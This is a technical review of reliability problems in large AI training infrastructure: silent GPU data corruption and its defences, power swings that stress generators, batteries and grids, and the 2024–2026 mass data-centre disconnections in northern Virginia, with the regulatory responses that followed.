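Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its first Gemini models. Both figures are old, and Meta's includes only errors that interrupted the run.

Lei and colleagues report a newer rate from ByteDance, whose system checked calculations during training. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every five days on a cluster the size of Llama 3's and one every 19 hours on 100,000 GPUs. About one GPU in 300 would turn out to be faulty each year.

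All the incidents recurred on the same GPUs, which suggests lasting defects rather than stray radiation. Removing those GPUs helped, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second. But the improvement may not last if many faults appear only after a year of use.

### What the defences cost and what they miss

The simplest defence is to test machines before and between jobs, but testing takes hours and misses faults that appear only with particular data. The vendor's diagnostics caught two of eight faulty machines in Lei and colleagues' comparison, and 30% of faulty GPUs in Zheng and colleagues'. An earlier ByteDance figure was about 70%, but Lei and colleagues' eight machines had already passed a strict screening that removed the easily detected faults.

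Another approach is to repeat the work. Doing every calculation twice reveals most errors but doubles the computing, and correcting them by majority vote triples it. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeat steps only after something suspicious happens. Two halves of the cluster then process the same data, and software compares short fingerprints of their results. This works only if healthy machines produce results that are identical to the last bit.

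Checking selected calculations is cheaper. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and for two matrices A and B,

(A × B) × 1 = A × (B × 1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Both sides give the sum of each row of the product, but the right-hand side gets there without computing the product. For tables with n rows and columns, the multiplication takes about n³ operations and the check only about n².

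Ma and colleagues found such checks unreliable. Low-precision arithmetic is a known difficulty because ordinary rounding can look like a fault. Lei and colleagues take the sums before the GPU rounds its results, then repeat any suspicious calculation when the GPU is idle. Because training often computes intermediate values twice to save memory, they also use software to compare the two results, which adds little overhead. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, builds on the same repetition.

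Engineers can also watch the training itself. Altenbernd and colleagues track the size of the weight changes and repeat the latest step if the size jumps.

| Defence | Extra cost | Result in tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor diagnostics | Hours per machine | 25% (Lei and colleagues) and 30% (Zheng and colleagues) of faulty hardware found | Faults that need particular data |
| Watching the loss or gradient size | Almost none | 25% of faulty GPUs found (Zheng and colleagues) | Small errors; the alarm comes over 100 steps late |
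| Watching weight changes, repeating a step | 1% (Altenbernd and colleagues) or 11–12% (Xia and colleagues) | Normal final loss in the first test; about 60% of the harm from sparse errors remained in the second | Errors that change the weights only slightly |
| Repeating suspicious steps on two halves of the cluster | Under 4% during the repeat | All confirmed faulty GPUs and 91% of injected errors found (Zheng and colleagues) | Errors that never arouse suspicion |
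| Checking selected calculations | 0.86% | All 8 faulty machines found, over ten runs each (Lei and colleagues) | Operations without a check |

The perfect scores may overstate the accuracy of Lei and colleagues' system. A count of confirmed faulty GPUs excludes any that nobody found, and other methods found one more faulty GPU that the system had missed.

Xia and colleagues computed queries and keys twice, watched for unusual values elsewhere, and multiplied the gradients by 2^15 during the calculation, which made a flipped exponent bit more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. This added 1.65 to 6.76% overhead and kept training close to normal. But they assumed in their tests that an error would not recur when the GPU repeated the calculation. Some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs produced errors on every repeat, so comparing results with a different machine's is safer.

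### How far training's tolerance goes

Training absorbs most of these errors, and the direct loss of time can be small. In Altenbernd and colleagues' stress tests, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. At 20 seconds a step, as on Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, that is 10 to 13 minutes, about the time lost to one slow restart. A cluster of that size already restarts dozens of times a day for other reasons.

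This estimate doesn't cover a faulty GPU that stays in the job for weeks, or the rare run that is ruined. The controlled experiments also used models far smaller than frontier ones, so they may understate the danger. One of Pei and colleagues' servers made no errors with their standard model but produced NaN values with a wider one, and skipping the affected steps did not stop training from breaking down.

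Tolerance also makes faulty hardware harder to find, because nobody has a reason to check when the loss looks normal. Even when the loss visibly jumps, the cause is unclear. At ByteDance, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two but not in the next two, then jumped again in later runs at different steps. Because the jumps were irregular, the engineers suspected the hardware. Making all calculations exactly repeatable has since cut debugging time there by 70%, with almost no effect on training speed.

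## Power swings inside the site and the wear they cause

In synchronous training, all the accelerators calculate at the same time and then wait. Waiting takes much less power than calculating, so the whole site's demand falls and rises with every step. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 GPU's power draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops calculating and starts to communicate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a job on 50,000 of them might use 35 megawatts while it calculates and 7 megawatts while it communicates. Checkpoints, restarts and failures cause similar drops at less predictable times.

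Ordinary cloud data centres have much less of this problem. They run millions of small, unrelated jobs, and some pause while others start, so total demand changes over minutes or hours.

### The size and speed of the swings

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200-generation GPUs. When one training job uses most of these GPUs, their individual power swings add up to large swings for the whole site. The paper doesn't give the size of these swings in megawatts, but the GPUs' power limit allows a rough estimate of the maximum. Meta limits each GPU to 1,020 watts, so together they can draw about 85 megawatts. If they all dropped by 80%, as an H100 can, demand would fall by about 68 megawatts. The real swing may be smaller, because well-written training software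 does some of the communication between GPUs while they are still calculating.

The depth of the swing depends on the job. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes an average drop of 30% during communication. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows a site whose load alternates between 50% and 100% of its rated power, and cites reports of swings between 10% and 100%.

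Engineers measure the frequency of the swings in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The 20-second steps on Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster correspond to 0.05 Hz. Krajacic and colleagues give 0.05 to 1 Hz as the usual range for AI training, with smaller and faster variations on top.

Swings this short seldom trip a circuit breaker. One type of power panel at Meta can carry a 10% overload for 17 minutes, or a 40% overload for one minute, before it trips. The harm comes from repetition. A 20-second cycle repeats about 4,300 times a day.

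### Why generators can't follow the load

In a power plant, a turbine or engine turns a heavy rotor, and the electrical load resists the turning. If the load suddenly drops, the turbine keeps pushing as hard as before and the rotor speeds up. When the load returns, the rotor slows down. Jensen and colleagues write that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, it would need at least 84 seconds to follow a 28-megawatt drop, and by then a training job would have gone through several more cycles.

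The rotor and its shaft therefore absorb the difference as changes in speed and twisting force. Metal that easily withstands one such twist can crack after many thousands of them. On a large public grid, hundreds of generators share each change in load, but a site that runs on its own gas turbines has only a few.

### Resonance

The generators on a grid behave somewhat like weights connected by springs. If one gets ahead of the others, electrical forces pull it back, it overshoots, and the forces push it forwards again. The system tends to oscillate in this way at certain natural frequencies. Losses and control equipment gradually stop the oscillation. This effect is called damping, and engineers measure it by the damping ratio, ζ. At a ratio of 0 the oscillation never stops, and at a ratio of 1 the system returns to rest without overshooting.

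If a load pulses close to a natural frequency, each pulse pushes the generators in the direction they are already moving. The oscillation then grows until damping removes as much energy in each cycle as the load adds. For a simple system with one natural frequency,

gain = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

where r is the frequency of the pulses divided by the natural frequency. The gain compares the oscillation with the effect of a slow change in load of the same size. When the two frequencies match, r is 1 and the formula becomes

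gain at resonance = 1 / (2ζ)

At a damping ratio of 5%, resonance therefore multiplies the swing by ten. With the same damping, the gain falls to 4.8 for pulses at 90% of the natural frequency and to only 1.3 for pulses at half of it. Resonance also takes time to build up. At this damping, the oscillation reaches almost 90% of its full size after seven cycles, or about 12 seconds at 0.6 Hz.

Slower pulses can cause resonance too. A load that switches abruptly between two levels is mathematically a sum of smooth waves, at the frequency of the pulses and at multiples of it. If the high and low phases are equally long, only the odd multiples occur, and the third and fifth are a third and a fifth as strong as the basic wave. In one of Krajacic and colleagues' simulations, a load pulsing at 0.2 Hz set off an oscillation at the third multiple, 0.6 Hz. For a job with a 20-second step, 0.6 Hz is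 the twelfth multiple, which could be at most a twelfth as strong as the basic wave. Such a job is less likely to cause resonance than one with a step of a second or two, unless its power also varies regularly within each step.

Grid engineers have seen large pulsing loads before. Krajacic and colleagues mention that particle accelerators, arc furnaces and smelters caused the same problem decades ago.

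### What happens in simulated grids

Ko and Zhu used a simplified model of the grid in western North America, with a total load of about 61 gigawatts. They added seven data centres of one gigawatt each and let a fifth of each site's capacity fluctuate, mostly at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. The grid's frequency then oscillated over a range of up to 0.2 Hz, which is as wide as the normal range on American grids (59.9 to 60.1 Hz, according to Jensen and colleagues).

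Ko and Zhu then halved the grid's inertia, the resistance of its heavy rotors to changes in speed, and the range grew to more than 0.4 Hz. But when they replaced seven generators with renewable sources, which lowered the inertia further, the oscillations were smaller than in the original grid. The replacement had removed a natural frequency near 1 Hz, where the data centres fluctuated most, and removing that match had a larger effect than lowering the inertia.

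Placing the data centres far apart made the oscillations worse, because the sites then disturbed several weak points in the grid. But concentrating them in one area could lower the voltage there so much that the simulation stopped.

These results probably overstate the danger to a well-run grid. Some of the model's natural oscillations were unstable, so they would have grown even without a data centre. Ko and Zhu also had to build their load profiles from published measurements of smaller systems, although researchers at Amazon and Meta told them the profiles resembled real ones.

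Krajacic and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, started with stable grids. In the smallest, they connected a data centre with an average load of 150 megawatts and made it pulse at the grid's natural frequency. With a weak connection to the rest of the network, the grid remained stable when the load alternated between 80 and 220 megawatts, but when the range widened to between 70 and 230 megawatts, the voltage oscillated more and more until it collapsed. The damping ratio was almost 25%, for which the simple formula gives a gain of only 2. The formula assumes that the response grows in proportion to the load, which isn't true of a weak grid under large swings.

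They then cut the generator's damping to a tenth of its original value, and the grid became unstable when the load rose and fell by about 41 megawatts around its average. Pulsing 10% more slowly raised this limit to 75 megawatts, and pulsing 10% faster raised it to 136. Slightly changing how fast a training job pulses could therefore raise the limit substantially, provided the operator knows the grid's natural frequencies. These shift with the size of the swing. In a second test grid, the strongest response moved from 0.62 Hz with small swings to 0.57 Hz with large ones.

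The third grid had two data centres in the same area. When they pulsed together, the oscillation roughly doubled, and when they pulsed half a cycle apart, it fell to about 3% of what one site caused alone. Krajacic and colleagues suggest that operators could schedule jobs with this in mind. Doing so would be difficult in practice, because two jobs with slightly different step times drift in and out of phase.

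### Reports of cracked turbines and worn-out batteries

Simulations of a grid can't show whether equipment at real sites is breaking. The main evidence for that comes from a Bloomberg investigation by Malik (2026), *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, based on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists in the US and Europe. Almost all of them said that the physical stress was evident. The specific claims have weaker support:

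| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Cranks broke off small gas engines at data centres | Several unnamed people |
| Gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks, and batteries now reduce the strain | One unnamed person; xAI's parent company, SpaceX, did not respond |
| Turbines cracked at much smaller data centres in the UK | The head of GeoPura, which supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power |
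| Demand briefly rises as much as 50% above a site's design capacity | The founder of Heron Power Electronics, which is developing equipment to manage power swings |
| Some batteries needed replacing within months or even weeks | The Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, and unnamed people who work with operators |
| Some sites are working only about 80% of the time | One unnamed person involved in financing data centres |

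People who sell smoothing equipment often know the problem well, but they also gain when customers worry about it. The claim about batteries is the best supported, because it comes from several people and from an organisation that doesn't sell such equipment. The claim about cracked turbines is physically plausible, but nobody has published an inspection report that links the cracks to training. Even if demand does rise 50% above capacity for a split second, it need not cause an outage. Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta's main switchboards can carry twice their rated power for about 30 seconds.

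An uptime of 80% would mean 73 days of downtime a year. The figure doesn't show how much of that downtime came from power swings, and new sites stop for many other reasons. Joulent is building a 2.67-gigawatt AI campus in West Texas with the energy company Chevron, and its chief executive told Malik that the start of power delivery has been delayed from 2027 to 2028. The extra time is for the engineering needed to reach the 99.999% reliability that Microsoft requires, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

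If the reports about batteries are right, many batteries could also fail together, in a common-mode failure. All the racks in a training job go through the same power pulses, so identical batteries installed on the same day would tend to wear out at about the same time. A spare battery that had been smoothing the same load would be equally worn.

### Are fires and power failures becoming more common?

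Worn or cracked equipment can start a fire. Texas A&M Engineering's *chemical engineers fight data center fires* (2026) lists battery failures, electrical arcs, faulty equipment and human error among the causes, and notes that they often overlap. For example, installing a battery incorrectly can lead to an arc.

The Energy Incident Register, a public list compiled from published reports, shows a rise in data centre fires and power failures. It lists 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in the part of 2026 covered so far, according to the Russian site ServerNews (*С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло*). The trade publication DCD reported the rise in 2026 in *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*. Of the 93 incidents recorded since 2010, 52 involved fire or overheating. Backup power systems and battery rooms accounted for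 22 incidents, and generators for 15.

The register has since grown to 174 incidents, and only three of the 81 additions date from 2024 or later. The average for 2010 to 2023 therefore rises from about three incidents a year to about nine, so the eight originally recorded for 2024 look ordinary. The 20 in 2025 still stand out, and growth in the number of data centres is unlikely to explain the increase, since that number can hardly have more than doubled in a year. But there were over 11,000 data centres worldwide in early 2024, so the 20 incidents are only the few that somebody reported publicly. More press attention would lengthen the list even if nothing else changed.

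However, the Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 50% of operators had an outage with a noticeable impact in the three years to 2025, down from 74% in the 2020 survey. The share was below half in a newer Uptime survey. Uptime's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) reports that the total number of outages is still rising, but the number per data centre and per megawatt is falling. Growth in the number and size of sites therefore explains much of the increase.

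Fires may be an exception. Donnellan and colleagues find that major fires have gradually become more frequent and name lithium-ion batteries in UPS systems as a clear contributor, but say rapid construction may explain part of the rise. Power problems caused 45% of the operators' most recent serious outages in 2025, down from 54% a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered that question in 2025, so the fall could be due to chance.

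None of this tests whether training wears out equipment. Donnellan and colleagues write that large AI sites are not yet a focus of their data, because most have only recently opened. Damage at those sites could be common without much affecting an industry-wide average.

### Filling the gaps with extra computation

In Ko and Zhu's simulations, smoothing the data centres' demand reduced oscillations much more than adding damping to the generators did. Operators can smooth demand in software, on the chip, in the rack or where the site connects to its power supply.

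The software method gives GPUs pointless arithmetic to do while they wait, so that their power draw doesn't fall. One version starts the extra work at a particular event, such as the start of a communication phase. Ardestani and colleagues considered a method like this, similar to one in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse and colleagues, 2025), but found that it would require too many changes to the training software. They also considered starting the work when power sensors detected a drop, but Meta's sensors were too slow.

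They chose a small program that runs on every GPU all the time. It works as follows:

1. The program continuously sends instructions to the circuits that multiply matrices, using only data already held inside the processor, so it takes up no space in the GPU's main memory.
2. It measures how long its own instructions take.
3. If they slow down, the training job must be using the same circuits, so the program stops using that part of the GPU.

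The program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, or about 66 megawatts if all 83,000 GPUs run it at once. In a test on a training cluster spanning a whole Meta site, it completely removed the power pulses caused by training and slowed the job by less than 3%. No other remedy has published results at this scale.

Smoothing power with extra work wastes electricity. Jensen and colleagues calculate that wasting 5% of the power of a 30-megawatt cluster costs over $1.3 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same rate, a 150-megawatt site would lose about $6.6 million a year. This is small compared with the cost of the GPUs. The extra work need not raise the site's peak demand, since it runs when the GPUs would otherwise be idle, but the cooling system still has to remove the additional heat. Smoothing also doesn't help if the program itself crashes.

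### Limiting the power of each chip

Limiting a chip's power lowers the peak of each swing. Ardestani and colleagues projected that reducing the limit on a GB200 from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would make it 5% slower, and reducing it to 900 watts would make it 12% slower. Meta uses such limits mainly to run more GPUs on the same power supply. At 1,000 watts, the additional GPUs would raise the whole cluster's output by 9%.

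For the same reason, the limit does little to reduce the site's swings. Each GPU's swing becomes smaller, but if the operator uses the saved power to run more GPUs, the total stays about the same. Limits are more useful for controlling how quickly demand rises at the start of a job. Such controls can also delay recovery, as they did in Meta's full-scale restart test.

### Storing energy in the rack

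Hardware in the rack can store energy when demand falls and return it when demand rises. Capacitors react instantly but hold little energy. The capacitors in Nvidia's GB300 racks cover changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. For longer changes, the racks rely on power limits and extra computation.

EasyRider, a design from Stanford University, combines capacitors and coils for the fastest changes with a battery for the slower ones. When the rack's demand suddenly drops, the battery starts charging with exactly the power that the rack no longer uses, so the supply at first notices no change. The charging power then declines:

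charging power after t seconds = size of the drop × e^(−0.1t)

After 10 seconds the battery still takes 37% of the original drop, and after 30 seconds only 5%. The supply therefore has about half a minute to adjust to a change the GPUs made in milliseconds.

Smoothing takes little energy. By the formula, the battery stores the size of the drop multiplied by 10 seconds. For the job that falls from 35 to 7 megawatts, that is 78 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of one electric car's battery. But absorbing 28 megawatts at once would destroy a battery that small, so operators must install far more capacity than they use. In Jensen and colleagues' prototype, smoothing used less than 1% of the battery's capacity.

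Such shallow cycles cause little wear. Jensen and colleagues' ageing model predicts that the battery would last about 60 years with a power pattern measured on H100s, and about ten years with deeper and more frequent swings. The batteries reported to have failed within weeks may have worn out sooner because they were smaller for their load, hotter or of a different type. Batteries in a conventional UPS, for instance, are meant for occasional outages, not constant smoothing.

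The EasyRider prototype handled 10 kilowatts and cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, equipping a GB200 rack would add less than 1.25% to the rack's estimated cost of $3.7 million. In a test with two old GPUs, EasyRider used 19% less energy than running extra computation to smooth the power swings. Nobody has yet reported a test on a rack of 100 kilowatts or more.

### Storing energy for the whole site

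A large battery near the grid connection can smooth slower changes in power demand for the entire site. Jensen and colleagues object that the operator must buy enough capacity in advance for the expected peak, that the battery is a single point of failure, and that the equipment between it and the racks is still exposed to the full swings. They are promoting a rival design, but their last objection follows from the battery's location.

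| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Removed training pulses at a Meta site (Ardestani and colleagues) | Under 3% of training speed, plus electricity | A software failure exposes the full swing |
| Limit of 1,000 watts per GPU | Projection (Ardestani and colleagues) | 5% of each GPU's speed | Power still drops during communication |
| Battery and filter in the rack | Spread sudden changes over about 30 seconds in a 10-kilowatt prototype (Jensen and colleagues) | $0.35 per watt | No test on a full-size AI rack |
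| Battery for the site | Reported use at Colossus, from one unnamed person (Malik) | Full capacity needed in advance | Swings continue inside the site |

The best place for the storage depends on which equipment is at risk. A site battery between the turbines and the computers can protect the turbines from cracking, but it doesn't protect a UPS or power panel closer to the racks. Several of the people Malik interviewed said developers in a hurry to open new sites were installing too little smoothing equipment of any kind.

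## Voltage dips and mass disconnection from the grid

Training jobs create power swings inside a site, but other disturbances come through the grid connection. Many of these last less than a tenth of a second. A data centre can stay connected through them or switch to its own backup power. If many sites in one area switch at once, the grid loses a large block of demand within seconds. This happened in northern Virginia in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026.

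### Faults, dips and ride-through

A fault is an event such as a short circuit or a broken wire. A short circuit pulls the voltage down over a wide area until circuit breakers at both ends of the damaged line open and isolate it. Engineers call a fault "normally cleared" if all the protective equipment works as designed. In the 2026 event, the breakers cleared the fault in two to three cycles of the alternating current (33 to 50 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid). Customers on other lines kept their supply and saw only a short dip in voltage.

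Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, disappear by themselves. After a pause, the breakers therefore close again automatically to test the line. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. One broken line can therefore cause a series of dips.

Ride-through means staying connected and running during such a disturbance. After a normally cleared fault, grid operators have traditionally counted on everyone who isn't on the damaged line to keep drawing power as before.

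### The voltage limits of computing equipment

The usual benchmark for computers is the ITIC curve, a graph from the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association. It shows how long equipment should keep working at a given voltage. The Council drew it for ordinary 120-volt equipment, but engineers use it much more widely. Its main limits are:

| Voltage compared with normal | Equipment should keep working for |
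|---|---|
| 120% | Half a second |
| 90 to 110% | Any length of time |
| 80% | 10 seconds |
| 70% | Half a second |
| 0 (no voltage at all) | 20 milliseconds |

Server power supplies store a little energy in capacitors, which carries them through the 20 milliseconds. If the voltage stays below 70% of normal for longer than that, the curve doesn't guarantee that servers will keep running.

The dips in Virginia were deeper and longer. In the 2024 event, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds at a time, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. A dip is often shallower inside a building than on the transmission line, but without a UPS, some servers could well have stopped.

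The curve covers only the computing equipment. Google's Dutch outage began with a voltage drop of three milliseconds, which any server could have survived.

### How a UPS leaves the grid and comes back

The effect on the grid depends on how each site's backup system returns to normal. NERC talked to the owners of the Virginia data centres and found three common patterns.

Most UPS systems are static, meaning they use batteries and power electronics. Some are large central units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others are small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. Both kinds switch to battery when the grid voltage dips and switch back once it recovers, so their demand on the grid disappears and returns almost immediately.

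A rotary UPS instead uses a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning until a diesel engine starts and takes over. Staff usually have to transfer the site back by hand, so a dip of a few hundredths of a second can remove the site's demand from the grid for much longer.

In the third pattern, the site's control system counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it switches the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it to the grid. Either kind of static UPS can have such a rule. The rule is sensible because repeated dips suggest an unreliable supply, and the batteries can carry the load only briefly.

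On 10 July 2024, the automatic reclosing of a transmission line triggered this rule. A lightning arrester, a device that protects the line from voltage surges, failed and caused a permanent fault. The breakers at the two ends reclosed at different times to try to restore the line, which produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours. The first three dips had lasted 0.17 seconds in total. About 1,500 megawatts disconnected in all. NERC found that all of it was data centre demand, and the grid companies' equipment had disconnected none of it.

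### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

The largest event so far began with a badly tightened connection. At 7:56 in the morning, a wire on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. The sleeve had apparently overheated because of bolts that had not been tightened to the correct force. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, sets out the findings of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, together with a preliminary timeline from Dominion, the local electricity company:

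| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | Breakers open, close again at once and reopen |
| 07:56:25 to 07:56:30 | Each end of the line tries again and fails |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 megawatts of demand leaves the grid |
| 07:57:25 to 07:57:30 | The last attempts fail, and the line stays off |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 megawatts leaves |
| 07:57:40 to 07:59:55 | Equipment that raises the voltage disconnects, and equipment that lowers it comes on |

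When the first wave of data centres disconnected, the voltage rose. According to PJM, this high voltage then caused the second wave to disconnect. The last attempts to restore the line may also have contributed, since they came only 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave. Before the first wave, attempts to restore the line had also failed often enough to trigger a rule of three dips a minute, but neither PJM nor Dominion has named that rule as a cause.

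PJM's total load fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, and Dominion measured a fall of 3,869 in its own area. The timings differ too, with PJM recording its low point at 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline. The total of roughly 3,800 megawatts is therefore more certain than the exact split between the waves.

That was under 4% of PJM's load but 22% of the load in Dominion's area. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, much sooner than in 2024.

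The event was about two and a half times as large as the earlier ones. Sudden transfers in Dominion's area removed about 1,500 megawatts from the grid in July 2024 and again on 17 February 2025. Smaller cases are more frequent. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in the trade magazine POWER, cites NERC's count of two reductions above 1,000 megawatts at data centres in 2025 and many more above 100.

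These were not all AI facilities. Dominion estimates that 70% of global internet traffic passes through its two main data-centre clusters in Northern Virginia, and neither Dominion nor PJM has published how much of the lost demand came from AI. The events are still relevant to AI sites because a UPS responds to voltage regardless of the kind of computing it supports.

### Why losing demand endangers a grid

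A grid has almost no storage of its own, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When demand suddenly falls, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. It reached 60.047 Hz in July 2024 and 60.092 Hz in July 2026. The eastern grid, which includes Virginia, usually stays between about 59.95 and 60.05 Hz, so the 2026 figure was clearly outside its usual range. That range is narrower than the one given earlier for American grids in general.

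PJM's operators quickly reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. A larger loss would leave less margin. If the frequency rises in proportion to the lost demand, losing 10,000 megawatts at once would take it to about 60.24 Hz. PJM (2026) estimates that it already serves about that much large computing load and forecasts additions of up to 30,000 megawatts by 2030. Nothing close to losing all the existing load at once has happened, and the sites are spread over a much larger area than northern Virginia.

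The effect on voltage is more local and may cause trouble sooner. Current flowing along a line lowers the voltage at the far end, so grid companies use capacitor banks to raise it. When demand disappears, the capacitors stay connected and the voltage rises too high until an operator or an automatic relay switches them off. In 2024, the voltage reached 107% of normal. High voltage can damage equipment, and if it causes more customers to disconnect, the voltage rises further. PJM's explanation of the second wave in 2026 describes one round of this feedback.

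Grid companies have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station rather than a large block of customers. NERC also warns that if thousands of megawatts of demand reconnect at once without coordination, generators that have just reduced their output have to increase it again at short notice.

### Protection that worked, or sites that left too early

In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, describes the July event from the data centre's side. A UPS switches over in a fraction of a cycle, a generator starts, and the servers keep running. Savalia counts each transfer as a success for the individual site. Data centre designers choose cautious settings because switching to battery costs them almost nothing, while a rack losing power can be very expensive.

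PJM objected to how the sites behaved in the same event. "They should not disconnect from the grid," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, adding that the sites were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early, PJM reported. In September, David Souder, who heads system operations, called this way of operating unsustainable, according to PJM (2026). PJM's descriptions of the event also became more alarming, though the facts had not changed. In August it wrote that the grid had seen no significant reliability impacts, but in November, when it was arguing for new rules, it called the transfers a serious threat.

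Both accounts can be right, because they concern different equipment. The transfer protected the servers but passed the disturbance on to the grid, and it happened in many buildings at once. Savalia explains that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the sites tend to trip together. This is a common-mode failure like those described earlier, except that the grid connection fails and the computing usually doesn't. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) compares it to the North American blackout of 2003, when each power station's protection settings made sense on their own but together disconnected so much generation that the outage spread.

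Under the ITIC curve, it is reasonable for a UPS to switch to its battery when the voltage is at 25 to 40% of normal for 50 milliseconds. There is much less reason to keep the site off the grid for hours after the voltage has recovered. In 2024, most of the lasting loss came from the counting rule, and a static UPS without that rule would have reconnected to the grid almost at once. Changing the rule could be cheap, since it is a setting in a control system.

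The data centres are only partly responsible. Their dip counters and the utility's reclosing attempts each had a purpose, but nobody had checked how they would interact. Savalia wants data centres to drop such rules for counting dips and utilities to publish their reclosing sequences. NERC advises grid companies to consider voltage-sensitive customers when setting up automatic reclosing.

Full ride-through would be harder to achieve. Savalia writes that it would let disturbances travel further into a building than current designs allow. Some sites could do it with new settings, some would need new firmware from the manufacturer, and others would need design changes that take years.

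Leaving the grid is also risky for the data centre itself, because the site then depends on its batteries and generators. In a mass transfer, dozens of sites have to switch to backup equipment in the same minute. In the Dutch outage, one of two backup systems failed. PJM and Dominion describe only what happened on the grid in July, so their accounts don't show how many of the Virginia sites had no problems.

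### The alert, the order and the new standards

On 4 May 2026, before the largest event, NERC issued an alert at Level 3, its most urgent category. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks grid companies to take seven actions:

1. Collect detailed technical data from data centres, including UPS settings, for use in simulations.
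2. Study how much of this demand the grid could lose at once, and where that would make it unstable.
3. Review the effect on the grid again when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as AI training.
4. Test new sites before they start normal operation, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% while the computers are running.
5. Fix weaknesses on the grid's side that could cut off data centres after a normally cleared fault, and work with customers on ride-through.
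6. Install recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication between grid control rooms and data centres.

The companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for failing to take the actions. The alert also doesn't bind the data centres, which were not registered with NERC. The fifth action's main aim is to prevent any loss of demand after a normally cleared fault, but this excludes reductions that customers start themselves, which is what happened in Virginia. For those reductions, NERC asks grid companies only to coordinate improvements with customers "where possible".

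The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) on 16 July, six days before the Virginia event. The order requires NERC to submit standards for computing loads by 31 December and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC considered NERC's voluntary timetable too uncertain. Such standards become enforceable once FERC approves them.

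The first standards passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October. They would cover sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. In May, NERC was considering a threshold of 20 megawatts. NERC sent a proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. This appears to be the filing due by the end of December, which would make it early. NERC had originally planned a board vote for 5 December, as POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reported in July.

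Meeting the deadline won't prevent another event like July's. Wharton explains that the first phase sets requirements for connecting sites and sharing data but no minimum for voltage or frequency ride-through. NERC expects to add one in 2027.

Regional operators are moving faster. Texas's ride-through rules took effect on 1 August 2026, according to Savalia. PJM filed its own proposal with FERC on 16 November and asked for a start date of 16 January 2027. New sites of 50 megawatts or more would have to show that they comply before connecting, and existing ones would have a year to do so. PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if the sites had followed them. The same kind of fault could produce the same result until the existing sites change their settings.

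### Training sites with fewer supply paths

The Virginia sites had enough backup equipment to disconnect from the grid and keep running. Some newer AI sites have less protection because their owners wanted them built sooner. Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) describes how an excavator damaged a power pole and forced the company to cut the power to one of its data centres. The paper calls this a textbook single point of failure and explains why the company continues to accept such weaknesses.

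The design Meta can build fastest is in effect a large tent, with a membrane stretched over a metal frame. It gets all its power through one main set of switches, while the older buildings beside it can draw on two. The power comes in on overhead wires, and damage to a single pole can shut down the whole structure. Meta doesn't say whether the site that lost power was a tent, and the engineers discuss supply paths but not batteries or generators.

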